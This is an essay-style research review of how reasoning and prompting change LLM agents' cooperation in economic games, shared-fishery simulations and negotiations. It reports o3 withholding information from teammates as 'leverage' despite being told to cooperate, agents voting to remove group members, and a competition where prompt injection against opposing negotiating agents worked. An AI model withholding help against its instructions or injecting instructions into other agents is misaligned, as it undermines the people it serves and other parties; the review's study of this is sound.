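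Adding a reminder to the prompt is a simpler way to encourage forward-looking reasoning. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often defected after calculating the payoffs of a single round, so the researchers added a sentence saying that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The reminder kept cooperation higher with a generous partner, but with an extortionate partner, which exploits cooperation, cooperation collapsed quickly with or without it.

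## Why would more thinking lead to less giving?

Turning on thinking took Qwen3-30B from always cooperating to never cooperating in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but the result doesn't show why. Models might give on impulse and hold back when they reflect, as people may do. Reasoning might lead a model to assume that its task is to win points for itself. Or a model might have learned to bargain, and do so even when it has nothing to gain.

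### Do people give more when they decide quickly?

Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In one of its experiments, students played a single round of a public-goods game in groups of four, with real money and a multiplier of 2. Students who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

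Rand and his colleagues explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, people usually meet again, so cooperating tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. They follow this habit when they decide quickly, but when they reflect, they see that cooperating doesn't benefit them in a one-shot game.

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, using a plan that Rand helped design. The table shows the increase in giving under time pressure, in percentage points.

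| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The apparent support for the hypothesis in the second row probably reflects who remained in each group. In the replication, 65.9 per cent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of the others decided too early. Excluding these people therefore removes many slow deciders from the first group but few people from the second. Rand and his colleagues had found that fast deciders tend to give more, so the two groups would differ even if the deadline had no effect.

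A rough calculation supports this reading. The deadline raised the share of people who decided within ten seconds from 7.5 to 34.1 per cent. If deciding that fast added 10.37 points, and the deadline had no other effect, the two full groups would differ by about 2.8 points (0.266 × 10.37). The replication's confidence interval runs from −2.60 to 1.86, which makes an effect of that size unlikely.

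The deadline made people hurry, even when they missed it. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the average decision took between 11 and 16 seconds under time pressure and between 22 and 34 seconds with the forced delay.

A ten-second deadline is still a crude way to isolate intuition. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) points out that people can think about the game for as long as they like as they read the instructions, before the clock starts. Ten seconds is also long compared with how fast people can form a first preference. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports tests designed to avoid such problems and concludes that the results support the hypothesis that intuition favors cooperation.

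Pooled experiments show a small average effect at most. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies and 17,647 people, found that intuition favours cooperation where defection always pays more. For its time-pressure studies, Bouwmeester and colleagues put the difference at 4.3 percentage points among people who kept to the time limit and 1.3 among all participants. In a later pool of about 80 experiments, which includes the replication, people gave 2.2 points more when the experimenters encouraged intuition. In six of those experiments, the experimenters explicitly told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without these six, the difference is 1 point, which could be chance. Capraro also objects that people given such instructions may choose whatever they think an intuitive person is supposed to choose.

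The evidence on simple giving, where only the giver makes a decision, is no stronger. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) pools 60 experiments and finds an overall effect of −0.015, indistinguishable from zero. Encouraging intuition made people more selfish in 57 per cent of the experiments and more generous in the rest, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. In a later version of his review, Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others and dislike ending up with less than others.

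The effect in people, whatever its true size, is far too small to account for GPT-4o's drop in cooperation. In a public-goods game with the same group size and multiplier, 15 steps of reasoning cut the model's cooperation from 96 to 33 per cent.

### A short answer is not an intuition

The comparison with people also assumes that a model's short and long answers come from something like intuition and deliberation. Psychologists who use that distinction mean two kinds of mental process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and dependent on working memory. A language model uses the same network for every word it writes, whether it answers with one letter or after a thousand words. When it reasons, it writes additional text that it then reads before choosing. Li and Shirado's response times of 2 and 26 seconds probably differ mainly because of how much the models wrote.

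A model's default also has a different origin from a person's. People supposedly learn to cooperate by dealing with the same partners repeatedly. Li and Shirado suggest that models learn it from training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people find considerate. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it answered immediately.

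Li and Shirado warn against taking the analogy too far. They note that a model could just as well start from the immediate benefit of free-riding and cooperate after considering the wider outcome. Gemma-3-12B came close to this in the public-goods games of *The Memory Curse*, where it generally contributed far more when it reasoned.

One part of the human theory may still be useful, the idea that reflection fits a decision to the situation at hand. If it does, reflection should reduce cooperation only where cooperating isn't in the player's interest. In Capraro's formal version, people who act on intuition play a Nash equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be repeated and have somewhat different payoffs, while those who deliberate play a Nash equilibrium of the game in front of them. Gemma's prisoner's dilemmas fit the pattern, since being able to see past rounds affected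 its choices only when it reasoned.

But the idea gives no firm prediction for most repeated games, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation can both be equilibria. It also doesn't rely on a claim about intuition. Reasoning may make a model's choice depend more on the rules, and the best choice under those rules depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

### A goal that the prompt never set

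Li and Shirado's prompts explained how players earn points but set no goal, so each model had to supply one. It could try to earn as many points as possible, help the group, or be fair.

The right choice depends on that goal. Suppose a player values each point that goes to someone else at w times a point of its own. In the public-goods game, contributing costs the player 50 points and brings the other three 150 in total, so it is worthwhile if 150w is at least 50. The same calculation for the other two cooperation games gives:

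| Game | Cost to the giver | Gain to others | Giving is worthwhile if w is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game | 50 | 150 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 200 | 1/2 |
| Dictator game, per point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A player with w = 0 should keep everything in all three games if there is only one round. Defection is then a sound way to earn the most points, though nobody asked the model to do that. The same arithmetic with w = 1 leads to giving in the first two games. On this view, models that reason give less because they are better at pursuing a goal that happens to be selfish, not because they are worse at cooperating.

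Some of what the models wrote fits this account. GPT-4o added a step to "ensure self-interest" in one public-goods trial, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that groups that failed to cooperate tended to give self-interested reasons.

The pattern of giving across games fits this explanation less well. Any fixed value of w should make a player most willing to give in the public-goods game and least willing in the dictator game. But DeepSeek-R1 shared its points as dictator and kept everything in the other two games. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen3-30B also gave more as dictators. In a preliminary test, Li and Shirado found that o1 contributed more often when it started with more points. Strict self-interest can't explain this, because a player ends up with more by keeping its points, whatever its endowment.

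A preference for fairness and a prediction that others will give little would explain these gifts better. In the dictator game, a gift narrows the gap between the two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a giver whose partner keeps everything ends up with nothing while the partner has 300 points. A model that favors equal outcomes and predicts that others will keep their points would give something as dictator and nothing in the other games. Reasoning may have changed the models' predictions about other players as well as their preferences, though different predictions can't explain the smaller gifts in the dictator game.

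Even if a selfish goal were the whole explanation, the results would still matter. Li and Shirado reply that models can choose cooperatively when a prompt spells out social preferences, but that such preferences are rarely known in advance. Someone who asks an agent to book shared equipment or divide a bill may not think to mention other people's interests. The agent then acts on its own assumptions, which can be wrong even if its calculations are flawless.

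However, a real request usually shows whom the agent is working for. An agent negotiating for a buyer may be right to put the buyer first, while an agent scheduling for a team has good reason to consider the whole team. A game that gives only points lacks this context, so it may not show which goals models would infer in real use.

A model told to pursue a selfish goal can defect even without written reasoning, as GPT-4o did when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points.

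However, reasoning seems to do more than fill in a missing goal. *The Memory Curse* gave its models the same self-interested goal with and without reasoning. When Llama-3.3-70B was shown no past rounds of the public-goods game, it always contributed if it answered directly and almost never did if it reasoned. Reasoning led Llama to act on a goal it had apparently ignored when it answered directly.

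A selfish goal also doesn't guarantee that a model will calculate its own interest well. In the collective-risk game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, contributing a fair share can be in a player's own interest when the risk of loss is high. But when the models were told that only their own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only one that contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. Most of the others gave less at low risk, where giving was pointless, but didn't start giving their fair share at high risk, where it could protect them.

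If models give less mainly because they assume their goal is selfish, explicitly telling them to help the group should solve the problem. This can be tested in a setting where helping doesn't reduce a model's own payoff.

### When helping costs nothing

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may be competitive because modern reasoning techniques come partly from programs that beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their results count against a simple version of this idea. Of their three cooperation games, only the dictator game works like poker in this way, yet four of the five reasoning models gave away more of their points in it than in the other two.

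Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, looked for competitive behaviour where it could serve no direct purpose. Ten copies of one model worked in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The prompt told them to maximise the company's overall revenue and to cooperate. The work went as follows:

1. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to do.
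2. Each task required four particular pieces, most of them usually held by others. A public directory listed who had what.
3. In each round, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it liked and at no cost.
4. A finished task earned 10,000 dollars for the agent that submitted it.

An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so sending doesn't affect its earnings. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent to a request, and one that followed its instructions would always agree.

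Yadav and colleagues compared each model with a simple program that asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others request and submits tasks immediately. The program completed 204 tasks on average. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. When a program made all the requests, the agents only had to send information and submit tasks, so the researchers took a poor result as a sign of withholding. A poor result when a program answered all the requests pointed to a lack of skill, because the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved.

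| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 achieved only a sixth of what was possible, but nearly all of it once a program did the sending. The same was broadly true of o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information although they were capable of doing the work.

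That conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. It completed far fewer tasks when requests were automated than when it had to make its own. If it were skilled but unwilling to help, relieving it of that work shouldn't have lowered its output. It had answered 94.6 per cent of requests in the ordinary runs. With automation, every agent received requests for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini began to neglect its own work. It submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4 per cent. It may have been overwhelmed by messages rather than reluctant to help. GPT-5 Mini's output also halved, although it answered a larger share of requests than before.

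The evidence of withholding is strongest for o3, which answered about 60 per cent of requests with or without the automation. But o3 also submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished, and so lost revenue of its own. It submitted all of them once a program took over the sending, so at least part of its trouble seems to have been handling requests.

### Bargaining without a market

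The agents also wrote a short note on their strategy each round. In 39.3 per cent of its notes, o3 used phrases that Yadav and colleagues classed as clear signs of withholding, such as those about wanting leverage or putting its own tasks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 described a piece of information with the value 100 as "a great bargaining chip". Every task paid the same, so the number did not affect what the piece was worth to anyone.

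In another note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". This could be a misunderstanding rather than a tactic. The printed prompt uses the word "transfer" for sending information and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy. Holding on to the pieces it needed would have seemed sensible to an agent until it sent something and saw that its own list of information didn't shrink.

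Because all ten agents were copies of the same model, a preference for trading could also reinforce itself. If each agent waits for another to send first, they all see partners who don't help, and each has more reason to insist on a trade.

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the set-up. One added a short protocol telling agents to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit tasks as soon as they can. Another paid the sender 1,000 dollars for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues and public messages, along with the agent's own past notes. This table again gives percentages of what the simple program achieved.

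| Model | Original set-up | Protocol | Bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 61.7 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 81.6 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 | 31.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 12.4 |

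The bonus almost tripled o3's output, which fits the view that o3 was withholding help unless rewarded. The bonus may also have worked as a hint that the company wanted agents to share. GPT-5 Mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, and o3-mini did too, by a small margin. If these two had understood the task but refused to help for free, the bonus should have worked better than the protocol. Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols fix a lack of skill and payments fix a lack of willingness, but of the three models they class as unwilling, only o3 clearly fits this pattern.

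An explicit group goal was therefore not enough to make every model cooperate. But the study doesn't show that reasoning creates a habit of bargaining, because it never compares the same model with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the best result, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which isn't one, had the worst. The evidence better supports bargaining as a tendency of o3, and perhaps of GPT-5 Mini, than as a general effect of longer thinking. More rounds didn't quickly end o3's bargaining either. With 30 rounds instead of 20, it still completed only about a quarter as many tasks as the simple program.

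### Do the written reasons cause the choices?

The evidence that models assume a selfish goal and the evidence that they bargain out of habit both come partly from what models write about their choices, and a model can write a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' notes may rationalise decisions rather than determine them, but argue that the same patterns recur too consistently to be meaningless.

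The position of the notes in each response makes them weaker evidence than Yadav and colleagues suggest. The researchers describe the notes as reasoning that comes before the agent acts, but the prompt tells the agent to list its actions first and then write a note explaining its strategy for the turn. A language model writes from beginning to end, so an agent that followed this format had already written its actions when it began the note. The note may still report earlier hidden reasoning, but it can't have influenced those actions itself.

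The notes also match behaviour poorly across models. o3-mini used the language of withholding in 0.1 per cent of its notes and GPT-5 Mini in 8.1 per cent, yet their results with automated requests were close to o3's. Some of the notes may come from runs outside the main experiment, since o3-mini averaged 27 completed tasks in the runs that Yadav and colleagues analysed for language and 103 in the main experiment. The researchers identified the language by searching for set terms, including the word "leverage" by itself, so a note about how to "leverage the directory" would have counted as a sign of withholding.

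Each agent saw its own past notes, so the notes could have influenced later rounds. If o3's notes had led it to bargain, hiding them should have helped. Its average rose from 34 to 42 tasks when the researchers hid the notes, but the margin of error was almost 13 tasks, and the researchers had also hidden the revenues and public messages.

The reasoning steps in Li and Shirado's first experiment are better evidence of a cause. GPT-4o had to write its steps before its conclusion, so they were in its context when it chose. The researchers also set the number of steps, so the fall in cooperation came from the change in procedure and not from some other difference between models. The experiment doesn't identify which step mattered. To find out, researchers could delete the step about self-interest from GPT-4o's list and let it choose again using the remaining steps. If it went back to contributing,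 the assumed goal would be the likely cause. If it still kept its points, comparing the payoffs may have been enough.

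## Can instructions on how to reason preserve cooperation in bargaining and shared-resource tasks?

An instruction can tell a model what to think about as well as whether to think. SCoT tells it to consider the partner's next move, and a reminder that players make mistakes led GPT-4 to forgive a defection. Researchers have tried similar instructions in tasks closer to ordinary use, where agents share a stock of fish or negotiate a deal. Two instructions from 2024 greatly improved results, but both did more than guide the agents' reasoning. One also told agents the sustainable limit, and the other required deals to be fair.

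### Five agents and one lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a model fish the same lake. It holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month runs as follows:

1. Every agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. All the catches become public, and the agents discuss them.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

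Each agent is prompted to optimise its income over the long run. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic: one has shepherds sharing a pasture, and the other has factories sharing a river.

The five agents can take a total of 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, without shrinking it. If they all keep to this limit, each finishes the year with 120 tons. If they all take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each finishes with 20. An agent who takes one extra ton keeps all of it, but the lake has two tons fewer for everyone the next month, so holding back is a form of cooperation.

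The effect of a small excess catch also grows over time. If one agent takes one extra ton in the first month and everyone then catches exactly 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 98 tons, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the lake is empty in month seven. Agents can avoid this only if they notice that the safe catch has fallen and take less.

Piatti and colleagues tried to help the agents by using universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of considering what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added one sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F was the current sustainable limit per agent, which is 10 tons when the lake is full.

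Across the models and versions, the sentence made the resource last four months longer on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. The table shows how many months the resource lasted without the sentence and then with it, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
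| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

The same hint increased Llama-3-70B's result from one month to twelve in two of the versions and had no effect in the third. Some models evidently couldn't apply it reliably when the story changed.

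### A moral principle or a number?

The added sentence introduces the idea of everyone acting alike and gives the result of a calculation that many of the models got wrong. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. The sentence doesn't ask agents to be generous, and their goal was still their own long-run income. Adding step-by-step reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because the original prompt already ended with "Let's think step-by-step".

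GPT-4o's catches suggest that the safe limit in the hint mattered. Without the hint, its lake lasted all 12 months, but each agent caught only 71 tons, or about 6 a month. With the hint, each caught 117, or nearly 10 a month. Learning the safe limit would give cautious agents a reason to fish more, while an appeal to conscience wouldn't obviously do so. Piatti and colleagues didn't test the limit and the moral question separately. An experiment could give some agents only the limit and ask others only what would happen if everyone did the same.

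*Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its own GovSim experiments because the sentence gives agents reasoning that a coordination method should produce by itself. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained common resources better than short-sighted ones.

Later models also differ in whether they need the hint. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the lake version three times per model. DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake going for 12 months without the hint and caught almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the hint but kept it going for all 12 months with the hint. With the hint, Qwen2.5-7B's lake lasted an average of 7.7 months instead of 1.

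Changing the story helped GPT-4o-mini as much as the hint did. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version they describe as mathematically equivalent, in which housemates have to clear accumulating rubbish. GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months in this version without the hint, and so did Llama-2-13B, which the hint had never helped. Collapse in the lake version therefore doesn't prove that a model can't sustain a shared resource.

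### When one agent takes too much

The universalization sentence describes what happens if everyone exceeds the limit, but it includes no guidance for an agent when only one of the others does. If four agents keep to 10 tons and the fifth takes 60, the lake is empty and the fifth has six times as much as anyone else. An agent that expects another to do this may do better by fishing heavily first.

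Piatti and colleagues tested a group of four GPT-4o agents, without the universalization sentence, by adding an agent after three months that cared only about its own profit. Across all three versions, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Curvo and colleagues also put GPT-4o-mini in groups with models that fish sustainably, again without the hint. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, a single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but agreed to a limit after the others objected, and the lake lasted all year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted all year in only one run in three. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it was empty after a month, before any discussion could help.

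The sustainable agents sometimes cut their own catch below their fair share to make up for the overfishing. That saved the lake, but it left the agents who had shown restraint worse off because others had overfished. Nobody has shown whether the universalization hint makes this more likely, since neither study combined the hint with a greedy partner.

### Thinking when the lake can't feed everyone

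In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) switched thinking on and off in a harsher version of GovSim. Eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each played in groups of five. Every agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. The lake gradually shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, including laws that removed a member.

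Rehm counted a run as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. One run in 40 succeeded without thinking, compared with 11 with thinking, and the groups in all 11 had removed at least one member. Thinking made agents more likely to propose and to vote for laws that removed members.

Whether this counts as more cooperation depends on whose interests matter. Thinking prevented starvation but increased inequality and left few members. Rehm reports an average of 0.82 remaining agents per run with thinking on, or about two per group among the 15 groups with any survivors. Groups without thinking that started with 100 spare units in a common treasury also succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, and ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. Rehm tested thinking only under this extreme scarcity, so the result doesn't show its effect where restraint alone could save everyone.

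Instructions about values had a larger effect than thinking did. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that removed one agent, and added a single sentence to the prompt. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on the sentence. Appeals to the community made agents much more willing to remove themselves than to remove others. Such an instruction may help the group survive, but other agents could exploit an agent's willingness to be removed.

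### A procedure for reaching a deal

The best-known attempt to guide a model's reasoning in negotiation is *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua et al., 2024). It uses a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players exchange messages to divide books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set. The researchers chose 44 difficult cases in which the players wanted similar things but an envy-free division was possible, meaning neither player would rather have the other's share.

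Their procedure, or workflow, led an agent through these steps:

1. List the values that the other player might place on the items, and treat all of them as equally likely.
2. Among the divisions that might be envy-free for both players, find the one that is best for yourself.
3. Propose it.
4. If the other player refuses, give more weight to values that would explain the refusal, and return to step 2.

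In step 4, the new belief in each set of values is (1 − λ) × the old belief + λ × the belief implied by the refusal. The number λ is between 0 and 1, and a larger λ makes each refusal change the agent's beliefs more.

When both players used the workflow, they reached a deal in every case. Without it, pairs of Claude 3 Opus did so in 48 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 64 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 95 per cent. GPT-4o also needed about 5 rounds instead of 18. The joint score rose from 5.7 points to 12.3 for Opus and from 11.1 to 12.1 for Sonnet. Both were close to the best possible average of 12.5. Models that had often failed to reach a deal therefore gained the most.

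o1, which reasons by default, agreed in 75 per cent of cases without the workflow and scored 8.8 points jointly, less than Sonnet. Being trained to reason didn't replace a good procedure, though o1 and Sonnet differ in other ways too.

The workflow also sets a cooperative standard: it has agents seek an agreement and consider only divisions in which neither side would envy the other's share. Hua and colleagues chose this standard because pure self-interest in such games leads to very unequal offers. The results don't show how much of the benefit comes from estimating the partner's values and how much comes from aiming for a fair deal.

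Results from another workflow in the same paper suggest that the fairness condition matters. For games with known payoffs, Hua and colleagues had models work out each side's best responses and look for a Nash equilibrium, with no fairness requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma, models using this workflow reached the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 90 to 100 per cent of games, even after four rounds of talk. Without the workflow, talking tended to move every model except o1 away from equilibrium and towards outcomes that were better for both players. Structured reasoning can therefore support or undermine cooperation, depending on what the model is told to look for.

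### When only one side follows the procedure

Hua and colleagues also tested giving the workflow to only one player. The table shows average points for the two players, Alice and Bob, with Alice's first.

| Model | Neither uses it | Both use it | Only Alice uses it | Only Bob uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55, 5.57 | 5.93, 6.16 | 4.88, 6.57 | 6.39, 5.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.80, 4.38 | 5.93, 6.25 | 3.66, 6.18 | 5.75, 4.14 |
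| Claude 3 Opus | 2.68, 3.02 | 5.82, 6.50 | 5.09, 5.53 | 4.86, 4.57 |

In all six pairings where only one player used the workflow, the other player scored higher. Hua and colleagues explain that a player who rules out unfair divisions makes more generous offers, while the other player has no such limit. The agent using the workflow also assumes that a refusal reveals what its partner really wants. This may add to the gap, because a partner could refuse a fair offer just to get a better one. The researchers acknowledge that deception could mislead the agent.

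But an agent that scores less than its partner can still gain by using the workflow. Opus scored much higher when it alone used the workflow than when neither player did, because it reached more deals. Sonnet lost 0.67 points by using it alone as Alice and gained 0.13 as Bob, a difference too small to mean much in 44 cases. An agent that already negotiates well has less to gain from the workflow and may give more away.

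Hua and colleagues describe the choice for Sonnet as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better without the workflow but both do better with it. That description seems to depend on a misprint. Their payoff table gives Bob 5.07 points when only he uses the workflow, but their results give 5.70, and only 5.70 fits the joint total of 12.09. With 5.70, Alice still does better without the workflow, but Bob does slightly better with it if Alice doesn't use it, so the choice isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

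### Thinking modes and written notes

Newer models reach deals far more often, which leaves less for a reasoning method to improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), agents for a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of goods, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. Nine models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but captured more of the possible joint gain (98.9 per cent compared with 91.0). They never accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the weakest did in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. These models differ in more than how they reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

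The two sides' shares of the gains depended mostly on what the prompt said about patience. Liang and Xu varied how much future gains were worth to each agent, and these settings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A company that wants a tougher or softer negotiator may therefore achieve more by changing the agent's instructions than by choosing a more capable model.

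Agents that reason can also fail to reach any agreement. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would settle anything still open. On each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave. With thinking on, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 reached agreement in none of 135 runs. In an electricity dispute, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of the runs with thinking on, but never reached agreement.

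Short written notes helped agents reach agreement where thinking hadn't. Before each move, agents updated a private record of their own and others' concessions, the current state, their view of their opponents and the open issues. Gemini then reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs and DeepSeek in 41 of 45, while neither model reached any without notes.

The notes seem to have worked because agents wrote them themselves. Giving agents the same notes ready-made changed nothing, which suggests the notes didn't work merely by drawing attention to concessions and so hinting at compromise. Allowing more text or unstructured private reflection also made no difference. Andric's negotiations had no points, so we can't tell from them whether agents with notes gave away too much. Andric considers agreement this frequent unrealistic for people and doesn't recommend the notes as a fix.

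A model can reach agreement often and still get bad deals. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9 per cent of the cases where one was possible but captured only 52 per cent of the available gains, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Andric's summary, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino and colleagues, 2026) found that models understood the other side accurately but failed to use that understanding to get better deals.

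*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting was valuable in a large competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Prompt injection, which involves inserting instructions to the opposing agent into a message, was also valuable. An agent that reasons about everything its opponent writes may be vulnerable to this manipulation, even if its own instructions never mention cooperation.

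### Do cooperative models demand less?

Affonso also tested models in three bargaining games and concluded that how often a model cooperates is independent of how hard it bargains. Models that often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in bargaining. When models played each other, their average demands stayed between 32 and 51 per cent of the total.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because the demand figures leave out the most cooperative Claude models, which played only against fixed strategies. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded only 32 to 41 per cent in one bargaining game, the Nash demand game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. We would expect this kind of difference between developers if cooperative models did demand less.

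Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because a low demand isn't necessarily cooperative. In the Nash demand game, two players each ask for a share of a total at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the total, and nothing otherwise. If one player asks for 40 per cent, the other does best by asking for 60. A player who asks for only 40 loses 20 per cent of the total without giving the partner anything extra, since nobody receives the unclaimed part. A low demand reduces the risk of getting nothing, so it may reflect caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who cooperates always raises the partner's score.

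A model's cooperation rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it will negotiate, and a reasoning method that lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma won't necessarily produce a tougher bargainer. The same model can also negotiate well in one role and poorly in the other. When copies of one model bargained with each other in Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers received about 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen.

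Negotiating in ordinary language can also change the result, but Affonso didn't test this. When Liang and Xu limited GPT-5 Mini agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent.
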